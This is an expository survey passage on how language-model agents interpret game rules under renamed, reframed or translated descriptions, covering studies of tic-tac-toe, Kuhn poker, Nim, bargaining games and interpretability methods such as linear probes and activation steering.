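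This would be a serious misreading for a designer who wanted goods to disappear. It resembles the errors with inverse win conditions, where models fell back on the usual rule, except that here the odd rule is never written out. It follows from what the description omits, because in GDL a fact lasts into the next position only if some rule carries it over.

Two small versions of checkers cause a similar problem. Their starting positions list both the black and the white squares, but no rule carries the white squares over to the next position, so a correct program drops them after the first move. The models often kept them, and changing the names did not fix this. In the smallest version, Gemini 2.5 Pro got none of the positions right after five moves, whether the names were original, placeholders, dictionary words or random strings. Its errors seem to come from a default that things stay where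 they are unless something moves them, whatever they are called. Rewording the text is unlikely to correct this, but an explicit sentence such as "white squares disappear after the first move" might.

### Five tones for one poker game

Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and the players may then bet one more chip, match a bet or fold. In March 2026, *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues) used the game to test how much the prompt affects a ranking of models. Its five prompts present the game as a gladiators' battle, a technical system, a spiritual journey, a night with friends and a spy mission. Six models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3 Mini, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B) played one another under each prompt.

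To compare two rankings, Xie and colleagues used *Kendall's τ_b*, which looks at every pair of models:

τ_b = (n_c − n_d) / √((n_c + n_d + t_x)(n_c + n_d + t_y))

Here n_c is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, n_d is the number in opposite orders, and t_x and t_y count the pairs tied in only one of them. Six models form 15 pairs. If two adjacent models swap places, τ_b is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. It is 0.2 if six pairs change order and −1 if the whole ranking is reversed. Xie and colleagues found that the values varied considerably between pairs of prompts and that models often changed places.

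The paper describes the prompts as nearly equivalent, but they differ in more than theme. Only the friendly version states that the two players can't hold the same card. The tone also suggests a way of playing. The gladiator prompt asks for "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance", while the spiritual one presents folding as a form of wisdom. A model that bets more under the gladiator prompt than under the spiritual one is arguably doing what the prompts suggested.

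Chance may also have contributed. Kuhn poker depends heavily on the cards, so models of similar strength could swap ranks if they replayed the tournament under the same prompt. The analysis compares only different prompts, so it can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

### A result that reversed

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, looked at how often models bluff. In their game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides how high the other player's claim must be before they challenge it. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, while one who makes a false accusation loses 2 points to the honest player.

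GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played ten games against copies of themselves with each of three prompts. The original prompt describes the game as a contest of claims and challenges, the second describes it formally, and the third only lists the payoffs. The table shows how often each model bluffed with a number of 3 or lower, as a percentage with standard errors.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
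|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9 ± 2.7 | 58.8 ± 5.0 |
| Formal | 67.4 ± 4.9 | 58.9 ± 5.0 |
| Payoffs only | 65.0 ± 4.7 | 57.7 ± 5.0 |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported the opposite, that bluffing disappeared when the prompt changed. The analysis program counted bluffs using a history field in the logs. The two new prompts did not fill in that field, and the program recorded the missing data as a bluff rate of zero. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the error when they went back to the raw records, and they withdrew the claim.

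The corrected effect on GPT-4o-mini is probably real, since it is far larger than the standard errors, even though moves within one game are not independent. But it cannot be attributed to the story alone, because the prompts also differ in other ways. The original prompt contains the word "bluff" and an example of bluffing, which the new prompts leave out. Only the new prompts show the range of permitted claims each round, starting from the player's own number. For Haiku, ten games are too few to show that bluffing did not change, as they could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

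It is also unclear which prompt made GPT-4o-mini play better. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, in which a player with a low number bluffs two thirds of the time, always with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. GPT-4o-mini came close to that overall rate under the new prompts, but it could have done so while bluffing with the wrong numbers.

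Their audit also uncovered a trap for studies of disguised games. In the main experiment, answers could be no longer than 1,024 tokens, and some models used them all up on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program then recorded a fixed move in place of the missing answer. This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2 Thinking's turns in the bluffing game and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5.4 needed more than four times as many tokens for the river story as for ordinary tic-tac-toe. Under a tight limit, a model could understand the disguised rules perfectly well and still appear to play badly. (The test of the three prompts had no empty answers.)

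### A grudge in Ludo

A story can also describe the players' past instead of the rules. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested this with Ludo, in which players roll a die to race four pieces home and can send an opponent's piece back to the start by landing on it. Six models (Qwen-Plus, Qwen-2.5-7B, DeepSeek-Chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B) chose which piece to move in 40 positions, each presented with two different histories. One history was neutral, and the other gave the player a reason to hold a grudge against an opponent.

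Jain and Kumar report measurable shifts in the models' choices. Both versions include a history, so an extra paragraph alone can't explain the shifts. The best move in Ludo normally depends on the pieces and the die, and past quarrels matter only if they help predict an opponent's next move. But people also take revenge in board games, and a model trained on human writing may continue a story about a quarrel in the expected way.

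The models were weak players. Across all positions, only 40 to 46% of their choices matched those of a search program that looks a few moves ahead, and Qwen-2.5-7B chose illegal moves in about 40% of cases. A player without a clear idea of the best move is probably easier to sway with a story. We don't yet know whether a model that plays Ludo well would also give up a good move for revenge.

### A wrong goal or a different style

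These experiments reach different results partly because they count different things. Rada and Lisý accept any optimal move in tic-tac-toe, so a model could switch from opening in the centre to opening in a corner without changing its score. A bluff rate, by contrast, shows a change of habit but not whether the model plays better or worse. Games with hidden information also leave more room for different styles of play. In a single hand of Kuhn poker, the player who moves first can bluff with a jack anywhere from never to one time in three and do equally well against a perfect opponent, as long as the rest of their play is right. Against a timid or reckless opponent, the same choices lead to different results.

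Rankings can also change a lot when average skill changes little. In the tic-tac-toe table, the ranking for the ordinary game has a Kendall's τ_b of 0.87 with the ranking for the B and W version, but only 0.54 with the ranking for the river story, although average play fell only from 94.9% to 89.0%. All the reversals are among the five models that were weakest in the ordinary game, with Flash Lite and Qwen dropping from the top of that group to the bottom. The ranking in Kuhn poker could therefore change even if most of the models played about as well as before.

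The strength of the model also matters. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played tic-tac-toe about equally well under every disguise, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled renamed formal rules far better than GPT-OSS 120B. The tests of tone and framing used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they give no direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Those models might be less swayed by a grudge story, or they might follow its hints more skilfully.

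None of the three studies of tone and framing shows that a model misread the win condition. GPT-4o-mini may have been playing for the most points under every prompt and only judged the risk of a bluff differently. A test for a wrong goal needs choices where the right move doesn't depend on style. In Kuhn poker, matching a bet always wins the hand with the king and always loses it with the jack. A model that folds a king in the temple has therefore got the rules or the goal wrong, while one that bluffs more often as a gladiator has only changed its style.

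## Does play change when the rules are given in another language?

Translating the rules changes every word of the description but not the game. Someone who reads English and German equally well should play equally well from either manual, but small language models often play better in one language than in another. In an August 2026 experiment, copies of the same model played each other, and which copy won tended to depend on the language in which each received the rules. A losing copy may have misunderstood the rules, or it may have understood them but reasoned less well in that language.

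### An early test with a robot

In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to follow typed instructions such as "open the drawer". One version of the policy learned English from scratch, while the other used a frozen encoder already trained on text in many languages. Lynch and Sermanet then gave both versions about 15,000 instructions with unfamiliar synonyms and about 240,000 in 16 languages.

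The version with the encoder succeeded 60.2% of the time with synonyms and 56.0% with the other languages, so changing the language lowered its success rate only slightly more than changing the words did. Such an encoder gives "open the door" and "ouvre la porte" similar vectors. The version trained from scratch succeeded 37.6% of the time with synonyms and 27.9% with the other languages. Random movement never succeeded, so 27.9% is surprisingly high for a policy that could not read the instructions. Perhaps the scene often revealed the task, as in the later robot tests.

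This robot used language only to turn an instruction into a goal. A language model may also reason in words before it moves, so the language can affect how it plans as well as how it interprets the rules.

### One model on both sides of the board

Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, had two copies of a model play each other, with each copy reading the rules and the state of play in its own language. They tested three small open models, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 3B, in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hebrew, Malay and Chinese. The games came from TextArena, an open collection of text-based games:

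- tic-tac-toe
- Nim, in which taking the last object wins
- SimpleTak, in which players try to connect opposite edges of a 4 × 4 grid
- Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides 20 units among three battlefields in each of nine rounds
- Kuhn poker over three hands
- the prisoner's dilemma over ten rounds, with messages between the players

Cell numbers, card letters and commands such as "[bet]" stayed the same in every language. Language models translated the rest, and native speakers checked it with the help of translations back into English. These checks matter because a bad translation can change the game. In a separate batch of automatic translations, covering 65 games and six languages, the researchers confirmed ten errors, including an inverted objective that would lead a model to play for the wrong result even if it understood the text perfectly.

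Each model played 400 games for every ordered pairing of languages, so two languages met in 800 games and each moved first in half of them. The total came to 518,400 games. To compare languages A and B, Cheng and colleagues used the win–loss margin

Δ(A, B) = (W − L)/N

where W and L are the games that A won and lost against B, and N is the total, including draws. In an invented example, English moves first in 400 games against German, winning 240 and losing 120. That alone would give a margin of 0.30, but much of it could come from moving first. When German moves first, English wins 140 and loses 220. Over all 800 games the margin is (380 − 340)/800 = 0.05 for English and −0.05 for German.

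A language's mean margin, μ, is the average of its margins against the other seven languages. The *language gap* is the highest μ minus the lowest. It is 0 if language makes no difference and would be 2 if agents won every game with the rules in one language and lost every game with the rules in another.

| Game | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
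| Nim | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| SimpleTak | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Averaged over the games, all three models played best in English, and Hebrew was among their weakest languages. The models generally did better in languages with more text on the web, but every model did better in Malay than in Hebrew, even though Malay has less text. Malay uses the Latin alphabet, so models may benefit from what they have learned in English or Spanish.

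The size of a gap depends partly on the game's format. Colonel Blotto magnifies small differences, because a player with a 60% chance of winning each round wins 73% of nine-round matches. In Kuhn poker, luck with the cards hides differences in skill.

A model lost immediately if it submitted an invalid action and failed to correct it, so some of the losses have nothing to do with strategy. In Kuhn poker, 20.9% of Ministral's actions were invalid in Hebrew, compared with 9.3% in English. Qwen's rates were 7.0% in Hebrew and 1.5% in English.

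In the prisoner's dilemma, the player with the higher total wins, but the English and Chinese prompts printed in the paper list only the points for each outcome, not this win condition. A model that cooperated to earn more points for both sides could lose without having misread the prompt. Ministral's large gap between languages in this game may therefore reflect a difference in how willing it was to betray its opponent.

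### Folded kings and imaginary lines

In Kuhn poker, folding a king suggests that the agent misread the rules, while bluffing is a matter of style. Gemma's highest rate of folding a king when facing a bet was 2.0%, in English. Qwen folded 0.2% of the time in English and 6.1% in Hebrew. Ministral folded 16.3% of the time in English and 23.7% in Hebrew, so it had trouble with the game in any language. How often Qwen bluffed with a jack varied much more, from 22.5% in Spanish to 47.4% in Arabic.

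Tic-tac-toe gave clearer signs of trouble with the rules. Reading through the games, Cheng and colleagues found that models playing in Arabic and Hebrew often described a series of cells as a column or diagonal when it was not one. The prompts number the cells like this:

```
0  1  2
3  4  5
6  7  8
```

A player that took 1, 4 and 8 for a diagonal would correctly try to get three in a line but would aim for the wrong cells. This failure of grounding comes close to misreading the win condition. It is milder than missing an inverse rule, because the player still tries to make a line and will recognize some of the real ones. The researchers call the error frequent but do not say how often it occurred.

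The researchers also counted which types of line each model lost to. For Gemma, diagonals accounted for 36.7% of losses in English, 43.3% in Hebrew and 45.3% in Arabic. Rows may be easier to follow because their cells are numbered consecutively, while a diagonal such as 0, 4, 8 requires some arithmetic. The researchers link the pattern partly to non-Latin scripts, but script can't be the whole explanation. The figure was higher still in Malay (50.3%), which uses the Latin alphabet. In SimpleTak, Gemma lost to columns most often in German (60.3%), and about equally often in Chinese (47.7%) and English (46.8%).

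### A strategy that some languages don't bring out

The Nim games began with piles of 3, 4 and 5. The XOR method described earlier gives only one winning first move, which is to take two objects from the pile of three. A player choosing at random among the 12 legal first moves would find it 8.3% of the time. The table shows how often, in percent, each model found it when moving first.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral |
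|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.9 | 80.8 | 34.6 |
| Chinese | 99.8 | 74.3 | 20.8 |
| Spanish | 99.7 | 38.5 | 22.5 |
| German | 99.9 | 34.1 | 19.7 |
| Malay | 99.5 | 26.7 | 15.6 |
| French | 99.2 | 24.6 | 31.3 |
| Arabic | 99.4 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Hebrew | 99.3 | 4.0 | 10.8 |

Gemma played the opening almost perfectly in every language. Qwen could clearly find the right first move in English, but in Arabic and Hebrew it did about as well as random choice, or worse. Getting the win condition backwards wouldn't explain this, because the right first move from these piles is the same under the misère rule, which reverses who wins.

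Qwen and Ministral also named the strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew than in English. Ministral occasionally switched to a Latin-script language while reasoning. It did so in only 3.7% of its Arabic games and 1% of its Hebrew games, but those games contained 70% of its Arabic mentions and 50% of its Hebrew ones. Mentions per game were therefore roughly 60 times as common in Arabic games with a switch as in those without one, and 100 times as common in Hebrew. The count may have missed descriptions in other scripts, because common names for the method, such as "XOR", are written in Latin letters. The first moves, which don't depend on this count, also suggest that the models could not use in Arabic or Hebrew what they knew in English.

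Qwen mentioned the strategy slightly more often in French (about 160,000 times) than in English (about 150,000), but it found the winning first move less than a third as often in French. It may have recalled the strategy in both languages but made more arithmetic mistakes in French.

### German rules with English reasoning

In the main experiment, the prompt told each model to reason in the language of its rules. A language could therefore do badly because the model read the rules poorly or because it reasoned poorly. To separate these, Cheng and colleagues kept the rules and board descriptions in a weak language and had Gemma reason in a stronger one. They measured how much of the gap this closed:

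recovery = (μ_swapped − μ_weak) / (μ_best − μ_weak)

μ_weak is the mean margin when the rules and reasoning are both in the weak language, μ_best is the mean margin when both are in the strongest language, and μ_swapped is the mean margin when the rules are in the weak language and the reasoning is in a stronger one.

| Game | Weak language for both | Only reasoning swapped | Strongest language for both | Recovery |
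|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | −0.22 (German) | +0.20 (English) | +0.25 (English) | 89.4% |
| SimpleTak | −0.21 (German) | +0.05 (English) | +0.22 (English) | 60.5% |
| Kuhn poker | −0.03 (Chinese) | −0.01 (French) | +0.02 (Spanish) | 49.3% |

In tic-tac-toe, Gemma played almost as well from German rules as from English ones once it could reason in English, so it must have been able to extract the win condition from the German text. Reasoning in Spanish closed only 17.0% of the performance gap in tic-tac-toe and 11.6% in SimpleTak, so most of the improvement came from reasoning in English specifically, not just from switching away from German.

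A reading test supports this interpretation. On Belebele, which asks questions about short passages in many languages, Gemma scored 79.1% in German, its third-best result of the eight languages. German was still its weakest language for both tic-tac-toe and SimpleTak, so poor general comprehension of German is unlikely to be the cause.

In SimpleTak, about 40% of the gap remains unexplained. Gemma may have misread some of the German rules or board descriptions, or it may be harder to reason in one language about a text in another. The Kuhn poker result is weak evidence either way, because the whole gap was only 0.05. If each average comes from 5,600 games, as in the main experiment, its standard error is up to about 0.013, so chance could easily explain an improvement of 0.02.

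The swap separates the language of the text from the language of the reasoning, but it doesn't fully separate reading from planning, because a model often begins its reasoning by restating the rules. Gemma could have restated the goal wrongly in German and correctly in English, in which case the swap would have corrected a misreading. Testing English rules with German reasoning would help to identify the cause, as would a swap in Arabic or Hebrew, where the researchers noticed the imaginary lines. For now, the German results suggest that a model should be free to reason in its strongest language, whatever the language of the manual.

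### Larger models in 30 languages

The self-play results come from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues warn against extending the results to larger models. There appears to be no similar head-to-head test of the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence is from *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. Both players in each game used the same model and the same language. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of games that a model finished without breaking the rules by the quality of its play in those games.

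GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 in English and higher in eight other languages, including Maltese (92.0) and Estonian (92.3). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.4 in English and between 69.1 and 85.5 in the other languages. Open-weight models varied more. GLM-5.2, the best of them, dropped from 65.6 in English to 40.5 in Irish, and Mistral Large 3 dropped from 54.6 in English to 12.3 in Maltese.

Even the two leading models scored relatively low in Romanian, with 74.1 for GPT-5.4 and 73.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4 did much better in Maltese, which has far fewer speakers, so the problem may be the Romanian translation of the games. Language models translated the games, and native speakers checked only six of the languages, not including Romanian. Each model also played just one run of about 400 games per language, so small differences could be due to chance.

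These games are poor tests of whether a model understands the rules, because playing them also takes skill in the language. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it. A model with a small Irish vocabulary would do badly however well it understood the rules. High scores are better evidence that a model understood them. GPT-5.4 could hardly have scored 92 in Maltese if it had often misread the Maltese instructions, so not every model must have a gap like Qwen's in Nim.

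### When language changes what players choose

In bargaining games and social dilemmas, changing the language can change a player's choices even when the player understands the rules just as well. The player might offer less money or trust its opponent less. Some of the best-known experiments on language and play measure such choices, and most of them can't distinguish a change in preferences from a misreading of the rules.

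In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku play 4,320 games against one another. The rules stayed in English, but an added line told the players to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi. Misreading translated rules therefore can't explain the results, although the models may have misunderstood each other's offers.

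In one game, a player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other player finally refuses. The models reached agreement in 93.1% of games in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. First offers averaged 43.3 units in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. In a resource-exchange game, the models traded more in all three Indian languages than in English but earned about the same payoffs, which seems to reflect a change in playing style.

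The comparison with English is flawed because the English games had no added line, and an instruction to "bargain" might lengthen negotiations in any language. But the instruction can't explain why opening offers were lower in Punjabi than in Hindi or Gujarati, since it was the same in all three conditions.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, did translate the rules, into French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese, and native speakers edited the translations. Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a GPT-4 model played the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. In the dilemma, each player chose A (defect) or B (cooperate) and received a penalty:

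| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Player chooses B | 10 | 2 |

Penalties were generally lower in English, which Buscemi and colleagues interpret as more cooperation. They suggest that the higher penalties in French and Arabic may come from difficulty interpreting the game. The choices alone can't confirm this, because a player could make either choice after reading the game correctly or after mistaking penalties for rewards. A selfish player who reads the table correctly chooses A, because 6 is less than 10 and 0 is less than 2. If that player mistook the penalties for rewards, it would choose B and appear to cooperate. A cooperative player who made the same mistake would choose A, hoping that both would get 6 instead of 2, and would appear to defect.

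In a December 2025 follow-up, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues used the same numbers in English and Vietnamese, multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. They suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku misread the smallest numbers in Vietnamese and tried to maximise its penalties. But a selfish player who had read the table correctly could equally choose A often, and two such players would also produce the highest combined penalty, 12 at the original scale.

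The paper describes the numbers as penalties in its results, but when it introduces the game it ranks 10 as the best outcome, as if they were rewards. Its table for the smallest numbers also swaps the two unequal outcomes. If the models were given that version, B was the better choice for both players and there was no dilemma.

The findings about languages don't agree either. Huynh and colleagues report the most constant defection in Arabic and Vietnamese in their main text, but in their appendix they report it in English and describe Vietnamese as the most cooperative. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), Llama 4 Maverick received lower penalties in Vietnamese than in English or Arabic, whereas penalties in the original FAIRGAME experiment had stayed high in Vietnamese. It is therefore too early to say that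 any particular language makes models more selfish.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found large differences in cooperation between languages, but its Arabic and Chinese prompts worded the objective differently from the others. The researchers therefore attribute the differences to the particular prompts rather than to language or culture.

A small change to the FAIRGAME table would distinguish a change in preference from a misreading of the numbers. Suppose a player received a penalty of 6 or 4 for choosing A, depending on the opponent, and 3 or 1 for choosing B. A player who read these numbers as penalties would choose B, whether selfish or cooperative, while one who read them as rewards would choose A. If a model chose B in English and A in Vietnamese, a shift between selfishness and cooperation could not explain the difference.

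## Why is it hard to see what goal an agent has taken from the rules?

A player's choices often fit several goals, so finding the right one may require looking inside the agent. This works for a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, because a few lines of code score the finished games and anyone can check whether three in a row counts as 1 or 0. This is one advantage of turning rule text into code. A trained network has no such lines. It converts the rule text and the observation into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and each layer computes new activations from the previous ones until the last layer gives an action. The wording, the position, the goal and the plan are all mixed together in these numbers.

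### Readings that agree in training

Suppose an agent learns tic-tac-toe from a set of manuals, half containing the sentence "A player with three in a row wins" and half "A player with three in a row loses". After enough games, the agent completes lines when the manual has "wins" and avoids them when it has "loses". It may have understood both sentences, or it may have learned only to watch for a single word. The table shows what the agent would do with a line under three possible readings.

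| End of the sentence | Follows the meaning | Avoids lines only if it sees "loses" | Completes lines only if it sees "wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wins | complete | complete | complete |
| loses | avoid | avoid | avoid |
| is defeated | avoid | complete | avoid |
| is victorious | complete | complete | avoid |

The training manuals used only "wins" and "loses", and all three readings earn the same reward on them. Watching the agent play from familiar manuals doesn't reveal which reading it has learned either. Testing one new word may not be enough, because the agent in the last column gets "is defeated" right only because the word "wins" is missing. If the agent could interpret each of k new phrasings in two ways, 2ᵏ readings fit the training texts, and testing one phrasing halves that number.

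These readings are not equally likely. An encoder trained on ordinary text will probably give "is defeated" a vector close to that of "loses", which favours the correct reading. But we can't tell from the training score whether this has happened. In stage 1 of MESSENGER, the game about carrying a message, three networks that Hanjie and colleagues compared with EMMA outscored it on the training games but won at most 18% of the test games, while EMMA won 85%.

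The same ambiguity affects language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small text grids to a goal square. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so in every run. An agent that pursues only the goal square would behave the same way here as one that also collects keys for their own sake. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

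Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, which would resemble the way other models associate "winner" with "more pieces". But we can't conclude that collecting keys has become one of its goals, because a model that wrongly expected a door further on would also fetch the key, even if its only goal was to reach the goal square.

### What an attention map leaves out

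EMMA's attention weights partly reveal how it works, because they show which sentence it matches to which symbol. When Hanjie and colleagues gave the trained network twelve descriptions, one for each entity, it put most of each entity's weight on the right sentence. It did so even for the mage, the orb and the sword, whose names it could learn only from the reward.

This is good evidence of grounding but little evidence of the agent's goal. The attention step only selects a sentence and passes on a summary of it. Later layers determine whether the agent approaches the entity or avoids it. Retraining those layers with the rewards reversed could make the agent run into enemies while leaving the attention map unchanged.

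A related experiment shows that an agent's goal can change even when the manual doesn't. Hanjie and colleagues added two objects that the manuals did not describe, gold worth 1 point and a trap worth −1, and trained EMMA further. Its score rose above the highest score possible in the original game, so it must have learned to collect the gold. An attention map could not have shown this goal, because the manuals had no sentence about gold for EMMA to attend to.

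An agent with a clear map from symbols to sentences can also play poorly. In stage 3, EMMA found the right sentences for each symbol but won few games because it could not tell two copies of an entity apart.

### Reading a plan from activations

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that tries to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For each possible answer k, it has a vector of weights w_k and computes the score

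l_k = w_k · g

where g is the vector of activations. The answer with the highest score is its prediction. Researchers train the weights on examples where they know the answer, and leave the network itself unchanged. A linear probe can do very little computation of its own, so if it predicts well, the network has probably worked out most of the answer already.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had learned by trial and error and had no separate planner. For each square of the 8 × 8 grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right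 and never. With 32 activations per square and five possible answers, each probe had just 160 weights.

These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations, so the agent must have worked out much of its route in advance. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some cases they first followed a tempting route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one that worked.

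A network may contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether the decoded plan affected the agent's moves. They added a probe's weights to the activations for a square,

g′ = g + w_k

which pushes the network towards answer k there. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. Then they added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases. With random weights of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34%. Redirecting a box was harder, with success rates between 56% and 81%, but random weights did much worse there too.

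This is strong evidence that the agent plans, but it doesn't show how to find the agent's goal. Every Sokoban level has the same goal, and a probe can only learn to distinguish things that vary. Training a probe for win conditions would require an agent that plays under several of them.

### Goals that come from text

The closest attempts to read an agent's goal from its network mostly involve instructions rather than game rules. *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that followed navigation instructions while a classifier predicted its current objective from its internal state. The classifier was part of the agent's training, so the result doesn't show that the objective could be read from an agent trained without it.

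Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a model that had not received such training. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four programming tasks, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, parts of the network that bring in information from earlier in the text, whose combined output indicates which task the model will do next. To read this output, they inserted it into a second run of the same model and asked what operation was going on. Three tokens before the code for a task began, the second run described the task correctly more than 90% of the time. (Another language model judged the descriptions and accepted partial matches.)

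The output also affects what the model does. When the researchers inserted it into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model wrote code for the same task in up to 96% of cases. The information therefore concerns the task and is not tied to particular code.

The model seems to look up its current task again as it writes, rather than store it. Partway through a program, Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger group of 250 heads received from the task list, and the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. If language models treat game rules in the same way, which remains untested, a model could apply an inverse rule on one move and the usual rule on the next, so checking its goal only before the first move would not be enough.

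Reading a win condition is probably harder than reading one of these tasks, because the prompts listed the tasks plainly and none of them contradicted a familiar rule. The same method did much worse when the model had to infer a rule from examples. Averaged over 39 kinds of rule, it described the rule correctly 36% of the time. It did well on antonyms, for instance, but badly on translation.

### Where the agent thinks the goal is

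In the grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, the aim was always to reach the goal square, but the square's position varied, so Arghal and colleagues could train probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. Even on the largest grids, the reconstructed goal was on average less than two steps from the real one. The reconstruction required a probe with a hidden layer, which labelled 76% of squares correctly on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39% for a linear probe. A more powerful probe can compute more of the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence about what the network has computed.

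The reconstructed map suggests a way to separate a wrong idea of the goal from bad planning. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were good moves on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been planning well but with the goal in the wrong place. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four directions and two of them are often good on an open grid. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (87% against 83%), so the probe had not recovered exactly the map the model was using.

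Changing the activations worked less well than in Sokoban. When Arghal and colleagues altered a single layer at the positions from which the probes had read the map, the model's moves stayed the same. They could change its moves only by altering all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Evidently, a probe can find the goal's position in activations even when changing it there does not affect the model's moves.

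*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) reports that directional language had a large estimated effect on the actions of a robot model called GR00T N1.7 but changed its internal representations very little. A researcher who looked only for large changes in the activations would have missed this effect.

### Steering a model towards the stated rule

Alam used *activation steering*, which changes a model's activations, to try to correct answers about inverse rules. The experiment used 100 finished boards from each VLM-Fix game, 70% to prepare the intervention and the rest to test it. At each of the last 12 layers, Alam trained a linear classifier to detect from the activations whether the prompt stated the usual or the inverse rule. Alam then trained another classifier to predict the answer under that rule.

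Alam also averaged the activations for each combination of rule and answer, using only questions the model had answered correctly where possible. For a new question, the classifiers selected a combination, and the intervention moved the model's activations towards the average for that combination before the model answered.

This improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mainly in the later of these layers. The gains were largest in Reversi and in Dots and Boxes, and small in Connect Four. The model's ordinary results may explain the difference. Under the inverse rules, its immediate answers were right 32.6% of the time in Dots and Boxes, 41.5% in Reversi and 48.2% in Connect Four. Each question has two possible answers, so reversing the model's answers would make them right 67.4%, 58.5% and 51.8% of the time. In Dots and Boxes and in Reversi, the model clearly had useful information about the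 board but drew the wrong conclusion from it. It had little such information in Connect Four, so there was little to gain from correcting its conclusions.

The rule classifier is a linear probe meant to identify which win condition the model has read. However, it may only detect whether the prompt contains "fewer" or "more". That would show that the late layers encode the word, but the model could still name the player with more pieces as the winner after reading "fewer".

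The classifier for the answer is a bigger problem. If it already identifies the winner, moving the activations towards the average for that answer may simply give the model the solution. The gains show that the late activations held enough information for a better answer and that changing them changes the model's output, but not that Alam found and corrected the model's goal. A better test would be to change only the rule and leave the model to work out the winner.

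Steering also needs examples of the correct behaviour. In a similar experiment on the altered animal pictures, the original models gave so few correct answers that Alam had to take the averages from versions fine-tuned to count legs.

### When English commands change their meaning

An agent's goal would be easier to know if the agent wrote it down. In a *latent language policy*, an instructor network observes the game and issues a short command, such as "attack with dragon", which an executor network turns into moves. Anyone can read the commands, but Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) show in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* that the words can lose their ordinary meaning when both networks train together on the game's reward. They call this *semantic drift*.

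Their simplest example is a game with two buttons. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. Let p be the probability that the instructor sends "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square, and q the probability that the executor does what the message says. If a correct push earns 1 point, then

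expected reward = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The reward is 1 when p and q are both 1 or both 0. When both are 0, "push red" means "push blue", and the pair still plays perfectly.

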